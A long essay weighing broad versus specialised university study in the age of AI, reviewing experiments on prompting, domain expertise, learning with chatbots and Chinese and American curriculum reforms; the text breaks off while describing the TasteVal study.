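Technological universities have long had to fit the arts and sciences around engineering. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for instance, has for decades required every undergraduate to take eight subjects in the humanities, arts and social sciences. The EDU Ledger's *Built for this Moment* (2026) presents the liberal arts units at such universities as a proven model for reforming higher education. Students at these universities come close to following Musk's advice, though they also specialise.

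The Illinois Institute of Technology, in Chicago, is using $76 million in gifts to replace its academic departments with interdisciplinary colleges organised around careers, according to The EDU Ledger's *As Federal Scrutiny of Degree Value Grows* (2026). The change coincides with new federal rules that tie funding to what graduates earn. The university is mixing disciplines to prepare students for jobs, whereas Musk expects jobs to become optional.

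In China, Xi'an Jiaotong University requires science and engineering students to take courses in the humanities and arts, and humanities students to take courses in science. All students study writing and some form of art. Yang Jianke, who helps run the university's teaching, told *Guangming Daily* (光明日报, *科技通识课，促青年科学文化素养提升*, 2026) that the aim is not for students to "learn everything". He thinks a good general course has theoretical depth but no entry requirements, and helps outsiders understand how people in a field think.

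Two courses in the same report show how this can work. At Tsinghua, in Beijing, Hao Han turned a specialist course on vehicle energy into a general one in 2020, and more than half of his students now come from other subjects. He organises it around the question of whether electricity, hydrogen or liquid fuel will win, which illustrates a pattern in how technologies compete that students of economics or history can use. At Shandong University, Song Hongxiao teaches physics through photography, mostly to students of economics, management, philosophy and languages. Most of the credit for a picture depends on explaining the science in it, and students earn extra marks for finding and verifying an error in an AI's feedback. Both teachers chose a narrow topic and taught it in a way that lets students apply the thinking elsewhere. That is probably a better use of a non-specialist's time than a survey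 of the whole field, and it partly answers You Xiaoli's objection.

Tsinghua also launched a much larger programme on 9 September, two weeks before Musk's interview appeared. Its computer science department published a "red book" on AI general education, which names "cognitive autonomy" as the central aim, meaning that people should be able to keep thinking for themselves when AI influences how they get information, form opinions and act. *清华大学发布《人工智能通识教育》红皮书* (光明网, 2026) lists four abilities that the programme is meant to develop: induction, generalisation, judgement and a kind of self-awareness. According to the explainer from AI光影社, this includes noticing that one may be wrong and adjusting how far one trusts other people and technology.

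The department has produced sixteen readers for primary and secondary schools, with free teaching materials. More than 300 schools are trying out the programme, and over 1,800 rural schools receive lessons remotely through a partnership with Tencent, a technology company that sells AI. These figures measure only the programme's reach, and it will take longer to find out whether pupils think more independently afterwards.

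"General" in the programme's name means that everyone should study it. The programme mainly covers the concepts, methods, uses and risks of AI, with some links to other disciplines. A pupil could work through the readers for every year of school and learn little about Rome or the structure of a bridge. However, the explainer favours a wider general education as the foundation of all schooling, with flexible specialist training built on it, and treats knowledge as material for exercising the mind.

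The programme also prepares pupils for the risk that they will ask a machine a question, get a fluent answer and accept it. This concerns the Tsinghua authors more than the difficulty Musk described, in which a person has obedient machines and needs to know what to ask of them.

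## The case for mastering one field first

People need knowledge to spot an AI's mistakes, and this can also be an argument for specialisation. Many teachers and researchers conclude that students should learn one field thoroughly before dividing their time among several. They were mostly addressing colleagues, students and university managers, and none seems to have been replying to Musk.

### Why experts gain more than beginners

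An, Baumer and colleagues argue in *Generative AI hasn’t changed learning* (2026) that generative AI, which produces text or code on request, appears to help experts but does not similarly help novices become experts. They argue that students need "a foundation of disciplinary knowledge" even to think critically. They say students slow their own progress when they use AI to get answers instead of using it to refine their understanding.

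Suppose a student has a hospital's records and wants to know which patients stay longest. An AI system writes the analysis in seconds, and the results show that some of the most seriously ill patients had very short stays. An experienced statistician would suspect that many of them had died, but a beginner like this student might conclude that the hospital treats severe cases quickly. If she had worked through the records herself, she would probably have noticed the deaths and remembered to look for them next time. A good AI system may well mention the deaths unprompted, but she still can't tell whether it has missed something else.

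Ethan Zuckerman, a columnist for the British magazine *Prospect*, also distinguishes between experts and beginners. According to UMass Amherst's *Ethan Zuckerman in Prospect Magazine*, one of his expert-level students can reliably produce 20 times as much work with an AI assistant, but he thinks AI is more likely to hinder people who are new to a subject because it may spare them the "hard yards" that teach basic skills. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the young professionals whose output gains most from AI today may be the least prepared to lead their fields later. Their work looks like an expert's, so neither they nor their managers have much reason to notice what they haven't learned.

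An and colleagues teach at Amherst, Smith, Vassar, Wesleyan, Williams and similar American colleges devoted to broad study, so their emphasis on a single discipline is more persuasive than it would be from an engineering school. But their students already take courses in many subjects, so the authors may be taking breadth for granted and defending the part of the degree that they think AI threatens.

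The paper seems to have come out of a workshop at Wesleyan in the summer of 2026. In *AI and Pedagogy*, Fowler, one of its authors, calls the paper a "shared reflection" by teachers of statistics and data science, so it draws on classroom experience and other people's research. Fowler also took part in a separate project in which the Government Department at Wesleyan, a college that prizes breadth, wrote down what mastery of its subject looks like and how AI bears on each part of it.

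An and colleagues call their view an "emerging consensus", which may overstate the agreement. Palmer (2026), in *New AI Learning Matrix Brings Nuance to “Wild West” Moment*, wrote in November that no research-backed consensus exists on how college students should or shouldn't use AI tools. She was reporting on a guide for educators that researchers built from more than 5,000 studies. In the guide, the effect of AI on learning varies with a student's age and circumstances. The two claims may both be true, since teachers could agree that ready-made answers are bad for beginners and still disagree on nearly everything they should do in response.

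### Better practice, worse results

Experiments on learning give An and colleagues a fair amount of support. *A Framework for Teaching the Responsible and Effective Use of Generative AI* (Davies, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. In a large field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did better than other students during practice but worse once the researchers took the tool away. A more structured AI tutor largely prevented this decline. Barcaui found that people who had studied with ChatGPT retained less in the long term.

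In a third experiment, by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, participants wrote essays like those in the SAT, an American university admissions test, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Vassar College's magazine article *AI? Meet Academia…* reports that the ChatGPT users had the weakest brain activity, which is not very surprising, since they did less of the writing. It is more telling that they were worse at quoting from essays they had just finished, and that as the essays went on they mostly copied and pasted.

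The results are mixed. Davies and colleagues note that Pardos and Bhandari found that, for some mathematical skills, help from ChatGPT produced about as much learning as help written by human tutors. The studies also vary widely in their designs and definitions of learning. In *Science of Learning Should Guide AI Use Decisions*, Schwartz and Hakala (2026) describe the evidence that AI improves learning as limited, and say that some studies suggest unguided use could undermine learning. Whether AI does harm probably depends on whether the student still has to think.

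Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, which may help students who want an explanation. It doesn't obviously help students who want to avoid the work, because they have even less reason to check a more reliable answer.

These findings are better evidence for effort than for specialisation. The studies compare students who had AI with students who didn't. None compares students who spent four years on one subject with students who spread that time over ten, and a person can copy answers in one subject as easily as in ten. Concluding that students should struggle mainly with one subject requires a further claim about how knowledge builds up.

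Part of the case for mastering one field first comes from learning scientists. Chalkbeat's *In the era of AI, schools want students to think critically* (2026) reports their view that problem-solving and critical thinking depend on facts and on domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the field a task belongs to. On this view, a student can't learn to think critically in general and then apply the skill to medicine or tax law without knowing some medicine or tax law. Chalkbeat adds that teachers don't always hear this.

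However, the same point also supports breadth. If critical thinking stays largely within the field where a person learned it, a chemist who has mastered chemistry will be a poor judge of an AI's answer about tax law, and someone who wants to judge answers in five fields needs to know something about all five. The argument favours depth only if a little knowledge of a field is worth much less than a lot, which is probably true for judging difficult work. The student with the hospital records might still have overlooked the deaths after taking an introductory statistics course.

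### Lazy thinking

Chinese university presidents raised a related worry that September, when nearly all of them talked about AI in their speeches to new students. *高校校长为何集体忧虑AI* (2026), a *Science and Technology Daily* article on the *People's Daily* website, quotes Gao Song, the president of Peking University. He warned that if people rely on machine-generated answers and stop checking what is true, asking where it comes from and looking for what lies beneath it, their thinking tends to become lazy and their creativity wears away. The article appeared on 24 September, the day after the first excerpts from Musk's interview, but the speeches were given at the start of term.

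The habits Gao wants students to keep take a lot of time, which is a reason to specialise, though he did not tell them to. A student who asks an AI why a currency collapsed and wants to trace the explanation to its roots has to find out how central banks hold reserves, why investors panic and which figures the government published late. That could take weeks. Nobody can do it for every answer a chatbot gives, so a student who takes his warning seriously has to pick something to be thorough about. Choosing a new topic every month would mean always starting from the beginning, where the questions are easiest and an AI's answer is most likely to be good enough.

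*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that statistics courses have students do some of their reasoning without AI and also practise using it critically under supervision. When students use AI, they could record their prompts, the code it returned, the alternatives they considered and the decisions they made themselves, so that a teacher could see which reasoning was their own.

### The AI that finished a chip-design course

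At a China National Computer Congress panel on 24 October about what universities should teach, Bao Yungang described an AI "student" that his team had built with GPT-5.5 and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The team spent 150 hours on it and gave it a full set of lecture notes (450,000 Chinese characters) from a programme called One Student, One Chip. The AI worked through the whole process of designing a chip, and the design was good enough to send to a factory. Bao asked whether universities still need to train students to do something that AI can already do.

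An article on the Chinese portal Sina, *大学学什么，才不会被AI淘汰？* (2026), argues that the depth of what an AI can produce depends on how deeply the person using it understands the task. Specialists wrote the team's full notes, which set out the principles, the limits and the order of the work. The article says the AI would obviously have failed if the team had cut those notes to 4,500 characters, or to a prompt of 450.

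The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The article reports no run with shorter notes, so the predicted failure is a plausible guess. A human beginner with only 450 characters of instructions would fail too, so the comparison doesn't show a weakness specific to AI. And once specialists have written the notes, anyone can give them to an AI. The case shows that somebody had to master chip design, which is a good reason for a country to train some chip designers but a weaker reason for any particular student to become one.

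Another speaker described an exercise that is better evidence for depth, or at least a better way to teach it. After students finish designing a chip, the teacher inserts three bugs at random and gives them an hour to find and fix them. A student who let an AI do the design would have little idea where to look. According to the article, someone who doesn't understand the underlying principles can tell only whether AI-written code runs, while someone who does can ask why the design takes that form and whether it hides a timing fault. Even as AI gets better at finding bugs, the exercise would still show the teacher which students understood their own chips.

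The panel also discussed a story that had spread online about an MIT graduate student who took 48 hours to prepare for an oral examination in an unfamiliar subject. He asked NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents, for the five mental models that experts in the field share, the three questions they disagree about most, and ten questions that would separate real understanding from memorised phrases.

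If the story is true, it indirectly supports the case for depth. A student who can learn the outline of a field in a weekend has less need to spend a term on it, and can use university for what takes years to learn. The article says the method suits an exam on the broad framework of a subject, but not courses that require rigorous proofs or a reliable feel for engineering. It also says the student succeeded because he already had a strong general education and good judgement, and that a weaker student would have come away with many plausible AI errors. So using AI to learn the outline of a field quickly may work best for people who already have a broad education.

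### Is a degree the place to do it?

In *The AI Economy Still Needs Beginners*, published nineteen days after the first excerpts of Musk's interview, Lilla Nora Kiss (2026) urges American universities to have students "master their disciplines" and become experts who can use AI responsibly to work more efficiently. She builds on a colleague's argument that universities need an AI strategy, and she wants them to judge that strategy by what students learn.

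Her example is Jaylen Carroll, who studies computer science at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. He helped develop a digital guide for visitors to the university's botanical gardens, and the gardens then hired him to continue. Kiss presents this as an unexpected meeting of AI and horticulture, but it fits the view that a person with one solid skill can pick up enough of a second field on the job. Carroll brought computing to the project, and the gardens already had people who knew about plants.

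Others doubt that students need university at all, and Musk has said so for years. At the computer congress, a speaker named Wen reported that quite a few students now question the point of university, or say it has none, because they spend years being taught knowledge that is ten years old. Some postgraduates have dropped out. Azer Bestavros, who oversees computing and data sciences at Boston University, rejects this argument as applied to his own subject. In Boston University's *AI Didn’t Kill the Computing Degree*, he says that "writing code was never the reason why we taught programming languages", and that the point was critical thinking and learning to check someone else's work.

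Bestavros has a good answer to people who think a computing degree just teaches students to type code. He doesn't answer the students Wen described, who might want to learn to check other people's work and still object to stale lectures. Their complaint is about where and how to learn. It doesn't weaken the case for mastering one field, because someone who skips university to build robots in a workshop may end up more specialised than a graduate.

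Workplaces may be getting worse at teaching beginners. In *Fortune*, Bove (2026) recalls that about sixty years ago the economist Kenneth Arrow developed a theory of learning by doing, which held that learning "can only take place through the attempt to solve a problem". Bove reports that the Atlanta Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, now sees AI making this kind of learning almost impossible for young workers. If employers give the easy problems to AI, universities may be among the last places where beginners can work slowly and make mistakes without doing much harm.

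### What remains in dispute

Musk recommended breadth but didn't advise against depth, and an ordinary degree can provide some of both. If a degree has 32 courses and the main subject takes 12, a student could follow An and colleagues' advice in those 12, doing the hard parts without AI, and use most of the other 20 to follow Musk's. The two pieces of advice hardly conflict at the colleges where An and colleagues teach, but they conflict much more in England, where many pupils drop either the arts or the sciences at 16 and then apply to university to study a single subject.

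There is also a case for studying broadly first. In *Rethinking Range in the Age of Generative AI*, Jockers (2025) borrows the writer David Epstein's idea of "sampling", or trying out different ways of thinking and working. He argues that studying mathematics, science, literature, history, philosophy and the arts forms the habits of mind that students need alongside AI. Sampling also helps people find out what suits them, which is the reason Musk gave in 2021 for reading widely. A student who commits to a field at 17 may spend years mastering a subject she would have dropped after one good course in another.

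A student may also pick a field that AI is about to transform. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) says it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive or struggle, which makes an early commitment riskier. But she can't escape the risk by not mastering any field, since an employer who wants a chemist will not hire someone who has taken only a few chemistry courses.

Creel (2026), in *Faculty are right that AI output is mediocre. They’re wrong about why*, argues that if AI amplifies what people bring to it, training critical thinkers is a practical task for liberal arts colleges. An and colleagues could accept that premise and conclude instead that students should bring expertise. Both sides expect knowledgeable people to benefit from AI, but neither has compared graduates of broad and narrow courses to see which group benefits more.

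The remaining disagreement is mostly about order and proportion. Nearly everyone would be satisfied with a few introductory courses, then a serious main subject with other fields alongside it. The exception is a reader who takes "the broadest possible general knowledge" literally. That reader would also have to give up the 12 courses in the main subject, and the research on novices suggests this would be a mistake for anyone who will have to vouch for an AI's work.

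An and colleagues are training statisticians whom others will rely on to find the deaths in the hospital records. Musk may not have had such a person in mind, since he was describing an owner of robots who wants a castle. If machines become so dependable that nobody needs to check them, someone who follows his advice loses little by never mastering a field. Otherwise, somebody will have to find the machines' faults, and a person who has only sampled engineering is unlikely to notice, for example, that the castle's foundations are too shallow.

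## Does wider knowledge help people instruct AI?

Musk's reason for studying broadly depends on the testable claim that people with wider general knowledge give machines better instructions. No published experiment seems to test exactly that, but several come close, and they support the claim less than he might expect.

Musk's answer mixed up different abilities that help people use AI: he called the skill "prompt engineering", but he was recommending general knowledge. Suppose a tenant in England wants her deposit back and asks a chatbot for help. Skill with wording lets her state the request clearly. Domain knowledge, here of housing law, would lead her to ask whether her landlord had lodged the money with an approved scheme, as the law requires. General knowledge may only lead her to suspect that some law on deposits exists, but it would help her just as much with other problems, such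 as a rash or a leaking roof.

### Wording

Since 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have been testing popular advice about prompts. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 1* that politeness improved a model's answers to some questions and worsened its answers to others, and that the effect was hard to predict. Threats and offers of money did no better in a later report, according to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*. Telling the model to think step by step, another common technique, modestly improved answers on average in models that answer straight away. Newer "reasoning" models, which already work through a problem before answering, gained very little from the instruction and took 20 to 80 per cent longer.

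Many guides also tell users to give the model a role, such as "tax expert", and Penn Today notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all encouraged the practice. The Wharton team tested it with six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, and found no consistent gain in accuracy. Telling a model "you are a world-class physics expert" adds no information about physics to the prompt. The researchers recommend instructions specific to the task, and a user needs to know something about the task to write those.

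These results are evidence against tricks of phrasing, but they have little bearing on Musk's claim. Each test question already stated what the model had to work out, so the researchers could vary only the words around it, whereas the tenant doesn't know which question to ask.

*Lost in Translation* (2026) examines how the quality of a user's English affects an AI's replies. Clumsy prompts did not lead to clumsy or ungrammatical answers. Prompts with better content, organisation and vocabulary got more proficient replies, though a proficient reply is not necessarily accurate. Oddly, better grammar and mechanics went with slightly lower-scoring replies. The vocabulary finding fits Musk's remark to Kamath that a large vocabulary lets people communicate faster.

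A much larger experiment separated the users' contribution from the model's. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, recruited 3,750 people, who wrote nearly 37,000 prompts for image generators. Some used DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI model, and others used its successor, DALL-E 3. One task was to reproduce a given picture as closely as possible, with at least ten attempts, and the other was to design a logo for an imaginary organisation.

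People using DALL-E 3 produced better images in both tasks than people using DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. In the copying task, this produced about half of the improvement, so the other half came from people adapting their prompts to the better model. In the logo task, adaptation accounted for about 7 per cent of the improvement and the model for over 90 per cent.

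Musk's castle is closer to the logo task than the copying task, because the owner has no reference picture to match. If the result carries over, people with open-ended wishes should gain more from a better robot than from rewording their requests. When the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite some prompts automatically, results improved slightly for logos but got considerably worse in the copying task, where only the user knew what the target looked like.

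For tasks with a clear target, Jahani and colleagues also model the quality of the result as Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort the user puts into prompting. A perfect result scores 1. If the user would give up k in quality to avoid each unit of effort, a sensible user stops when more effort would add less than k per unit. The quality at that point is 1 − k/(θs).

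As an invented example, suppose k is 0.01 and the model's capacity is 0.2. A user with a skill of 0.5 reaches a quality of 0.90, and a user with half that skill reaches 0.80. With a model four times as capable, they reach 0.975 and 0.95, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 2.5. The formula implies that as models improve, skill at prompting makes less difference to how well a person can match a known target.

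Practice may still help. In its March report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, and about 3 points more likely among people doing the same kind of task. They may have learned by doing, or people who got poor results may have quit within six months, leaving the more successful users in the group. In either case, a student can get this sort of practice whether they study one subject or several.

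### Domain knowledge

The most useful experiment on domain knowledge took place at IG, a British online trading company. For *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked staff from different departments to do a job that only some of them normally do. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts, who regularly write articles for IG's website; 26 marketing specialists, who do related work but don't usually write such articles; and 40 technology specialists, such as data scientists and software developers.

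Everyone first planned an article on investing, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers picked at random who could use IG's own AI tools, and graded the work on a scale developed by the company's head of research. Rand (2026) gives the average grades of those who had AI in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*:

| Group, working with AI | Plan (out of 5) | Finished article (out of 5) |
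|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

Without AI, the web analysts planned much better than the marketing and technology specialists. With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, and planning took 23 minutes on average instead of 63. Writing took 22 minutes instead of 87. The marketing specialists also caught up with the web analysts on the finished article, but the technology specialists remained about 13 per cent behind.

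*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) explains that the technology specialists had the same tools as the marketing specialists but often made the AI's text worse by editing it. They cut phrases that sounded like marketing, removed the lines inviting readers to act, and shortened articles below the length that works best with search engines. These would be reasonable edits to a technical manual. One data scientist did the opposite and admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'". The marketing specialists could improve the drafts because they knew what a good article of this kind looks like.

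Planning an article is more relevant to Musk's advice than writing one, because it is closer to saying what one wants. With AI, people with no marketing background planned as well as the specialists, which suggests that users need less knowledge to ask for something than Musk supposes. However, IG had already decided that it wanted an article about investing, whereas a person with a thousand robots first has to decide what they want.

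The experiment also included only 12 web analysts, some of whom worked without AI, so the averages in the top row come from a handful of people. The researchers found no significant differences in planning, but with so few analysts they could have missed a modest one. The team designed the experiment in 2024, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit to move as AI improves.

One of their conclusions gives more support to broad knowledge. They think people will become valuable less for repeated practice at one job and more for "broader foundational knowledge" that lets them work with AI. The marketing specialists were not web analysts, but knowing the basics of a neighbouring field was enough. Perhaps a software developer who had taken one good marketing course would have kept the invitation to readers in place. The researchers didn't test that, though it would be easy to try.

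Anthropic has found something similar in sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. People who knew more about a task's subject got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often, but experts did only modestly better than people at an intermediate level. People from other major occupations succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. If this is right, someone with intermediate knowledge of four fields can use AI well in all four, while an expert in one gains only a little extra in that field. This is probably the best empirical argument for breadth to date. But Anthropic observed these users and didn't assign their tasks, so the more knowledgeable ones may have chosen jobs that were easier to specify. An intermediate level is also a good deal more than most people retain from an introductory course.

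Some employers report that generalists do well with AI. Wharton Generative AI Labs summarised 20 interviews at video game studios and reported the largest gains at studios organised around AI from the start. Small teams of generalists there did the work of separate specialist departments, and production cycles fell from months to weeks. But the founders of these studios presumably chose unusually able generalists and had good reason to praise the arrangement.

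### General knowledge

In January, Anthropic (2026) published figures that look like strong support for Musk. Its *Economic primitives* report covers a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt and each answer. Anthropic averaged the estimates by country and by US state, and found a correlation between prompts and answers of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across the states. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly.) Anthropic took this to suggest that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be".

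That conclusion is too strong, for several reasons. The figures describe the reading level of the text rather than the user's schooling, so a physics professor who asks for a recipe counts as someone with a modest education.

The subject of a conversation also raises or lowers both numbers together. A question about the tax treatment of share options contains difficult words, and so does any adequate answer. A later report, Anthropic's June *Economic Index* (2026), sorted conversations by what they produced. Prompts in conversations that produced an academic paper took more than 16 years of education to understand, while prompts for recipes took fewer than ten.

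A simpler answer is not necessarily a worse one. Claude may be matching the user's style, as a good doctor does when explaining the same illness to a colleague and to a child. The June figures also suggest that Claude's answers are not limited to the user's own level. They were about one year of education above the prompts on average, and 2.6 years above when people asked for images and graphics.

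Countries also differ in many ways besides education, including income and the kinds of people who use Claude. Anthropic warns in the January report that its measures may be proxies for other conditions.

A more direct measure in the same report is how often Claude succeeded at the task, again in Claude's own judgement. Countries with more sophisticated prompts had less success, the opposite of what would be expected if educated prompting made Claude more effective. Among US states, more sophisticated prompts went with more success, but the relationship disappeared once Anthropic allowed for other differences. Anthropic suggests that educated populations attempt harder tasks, which is plausible and shows why such comparisons can't settle the matter. Researchers have to give people with different educations the same task to learn whether education improves the result.

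In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, and divided them by schooling. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further course, and the better educated group had completed more than half. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, read several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The researchers chose at random who could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

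Without AI, the better educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher than the less educated group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average better educated participant scored higher than about 71 per cent of the less educated. With AI, the gap shrank to 0.139 standard deviations, because the less educated group improved by 1.242 and the better educated group by 0.834.

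The researchers then read the chat logs to see why some of the gap remained. Better educated people used the assistant somewhat more effectively, for instance by writing more detailed prompts and organising the work better. So education seems to help people instruct AI, as Musk says. But it made much less difference with AI than without it, which is less encouraging for a student deciding how long to stay in education.

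AI almost certainly narrowed the gap, since the assistant was assigned at random. University attendance was not, though, and people who stay in education may already have been better at reading or more patient with dull tasks, which could explain the better prompts. Grouping people by education also doesn't measure breadth of knowledge, since someone who had studied only accounting for five years would count as better educated.

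The design also doesn't test whether people can think of a question themselves, which Musk cares about too. The boss's email stated the problem, and the researchers supplied all the information participants needed so that nobody would benefit from knowing a particular industry.

People who have to think of their own questions may get more uneven results. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business assistant. On average, the assistant made no significant difference to revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost. Good judgement about what to ask and which advice to take might explain this, as might having enough money to act on the advice.

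### What beginners don't know to ask

A smaller trial comes closer to Musk's idea that people need knowledge to formulate a question. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, teach themselves how large language models work. They were to study for at least three hours a day for three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use any resource except ChatGPT and similar tools. The ChatGPT group averaged 56 per cent in the final exam and the others 48 per cent.

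Students' skill in writing prompts and in filtering and checking the replies predicted how much they gained from ChatGPT, but their grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not. This seems to count against Musk's advice, because it suggests that people need practice with AI rather than more knowledge. But the paper is inconsistent about how the researchers measured this skill, describing it as self-rated in one place and inferred from behaviour in another. Also, 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 in the group with it, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

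In the trial, Anand and Idan gave some of the beginners using ChatGPT an outline of the essential topics and a sensible order in which to study them. These students averaged 45 per cent in the exam, against 38 per cent for beginners who had ChatGPT alone. Others who had to study for an extra hour a day without the outline averaged 37 per cent. The improvement from the outline narrowly missed the usual standard for ruling out chance, but it makes sense, because a beginner who has never heard of "attention", a central mechanism in these models, won't ask ChatGPT to explain it, however many hours she has.

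Musk could fairly cite this as evidence that people must know a little before they can ask. But it supports his advice to study widely less well, because a list of topics may have done for these students what he expects years of wide study to do, and a chatbot could write such a list for anyone who thought to ask for one. General knowledge would then be most useful to people who don't realise they need the list.

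### Asking and checking

A person can ask an excellent question and then accept a wrong answer. Asking well requires some idea of what is possible and worth having, while checking requires some idea of what a correct or good answer looks like. Musk spoke only about asking, but the technology specialists at IG managed the part that resembles asking and did poorly at judging the result.

Schoolchildren also have trouble checking AI's answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a workshop that taught middle-school pupils to be more critical of AI. Two days later, they used a chatbot for science problems and did modestly better than pupils who had not attended. But even with its help, both groups averaged only about 11 or 12 out of 20. The work didn't count towards their grades, so some may not have tried very hard. Still, a chatbot's fluent answers are of limited use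 to a pupil who can't tell which parts matter.

Wide knowledge should help with some kinds of checking. Suppose an AI system tells a family that a 5-kilowatt electric heater will warm their 50,000-litre swimming pool from 15 to 27 degrees overnight. Anyone who remembers school physics can work out that this is wrong. Warming the pool that much takes about 700 kilowatt-hours, and in ten hours the heater supplies only 50, enough to warm it by less than one degree.

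They would need one to notice that the heater suits a milder climate than theirs, or that its pump will corrode in salt water. As models improve, they are also likely to stop making gross errors, like the one about the pool, first. If so, more of the remaining errors will be ones that only a specialist can catch, and broad study will stop being useful for checking answers sooner than deep study does. Broad study could remain useful for longer in deciding what to ask, at least until AI systems become good at choosing questions themselves.

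### The missing experiment

The evidence is fairly consistent that set phrases do little for current models, while clear content and practice with the tools probably still help. Domain knowledge matters a good deal, mainly when someone has to judge or finish the work, and a moderate amount may provide most of the benefit. People with more schooling tend to write slightly better prompts, but it is still unknown whether people with wider schooling do too.

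To find out, researchers could recruit graduates who had similar test scores before university, half from broad degrees and half from specialised ones. It would be better to compare applicants who won and lost a lottery for places on a broad university course, since the two groups would have been similar beforehand. All participants would use the same AI system for several tasks in fields none of them had studied.

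Some tasks would have to be open-ended. Participants might receive a budget and a description of a small town that is losing its young people, then decide what to ask the AI to design. Judges who didn't know anyone's background would grade the requests separately from the results, because a good AI can produce a good result from a poor request. Other tasks would test how well participants find errors planted in finished answers. Everyone would also do a few tasks without AI. Musk's argument holds only if broad graduates keep a clear advantage when both groups have AI, and Cruces and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage could shrink.

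Adding a third group of specialists, who get a one-page outline of each unfamiliar field, would show whether a few minutes' reading can replace years of general education. Testing a version of the AI that asks questions before starting work would show whether its questions can also replace that education.

The experiment would need about 800 people in each of its three groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a benefit from breadth of 0.139 standard deviations, the gap that remained between Cruces and colleagues' two groups when they used AI. The total of about 2,400 people is roughly twice the number who took part in Argentina and well below the number who wrote prompts for Jahani and colleagues.

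## Will people still be the ones who frame the questions?

Musk assumed that people would keep formulating questions and that machines would answer them. If AI gets good at formulating questions too, a student could follow his advice for years and end up with a skill that few people need.

"Formulate the question" covers at least three jobs. The first is choosing an aim, as when a town council decides it wants fewer cyclists to die on its roads, even if car journeys take longer. The second is posing a task that has an answer, such as finding the ten junctions with the most injuries per thousand cyclists and estimating how many injuries each redesign would prevent. The third is choosing each next step once the work starts. If most crashes turn out to happen after dark, for example, it makes sense to look at the street lights before moving any kerbs.

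An AI system could set the task and choose every step without having to decide whether cyclists' lives matter more than drivers' time. Nearly all the evidence on how far AI has taken on this work comes from its use in research, while its use in town councils has been studied less. Much of the evidence comes from AI research in particular, which AI companies are keen to automate.

### Choosing the next step

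On 6 October, OpenAI posted hundreds of papers by an internal model on open problems in mathematics. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) adds that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. For those results, people stated the problem and the model determined all the steps.

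*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of all the problems it tried. Human mathematicians had left these problems open, so the rate is better than it sounds.

Open problems in mathematics are also unusually well-posed tasks, and mathematicians had already decided that these questions were worth asking and stated them precisely. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so it is hard to tell how much expertise went into the others. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note that collects AI discoveries in several fields, warns that a generic prompt can hide the expertise people used to choose the problem, train the model and verify the solution.

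Some of the prompts in that note came from people with no special training. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked another model to spend the night looking for ways to break into software, and by morning it had produced a complete, working attack. Sumner had to know that the Riemann hypothesis existed and that somebody might as well try it. This is the kind of general knowledge Musk recommends, but a person can get it from one chapter of a popular book.

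In experimental research the next step is less obvious, because each result changes what is worth trying. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI models on eight AI research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The models only designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate AI agent, the same one for every participant, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. They also hired 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

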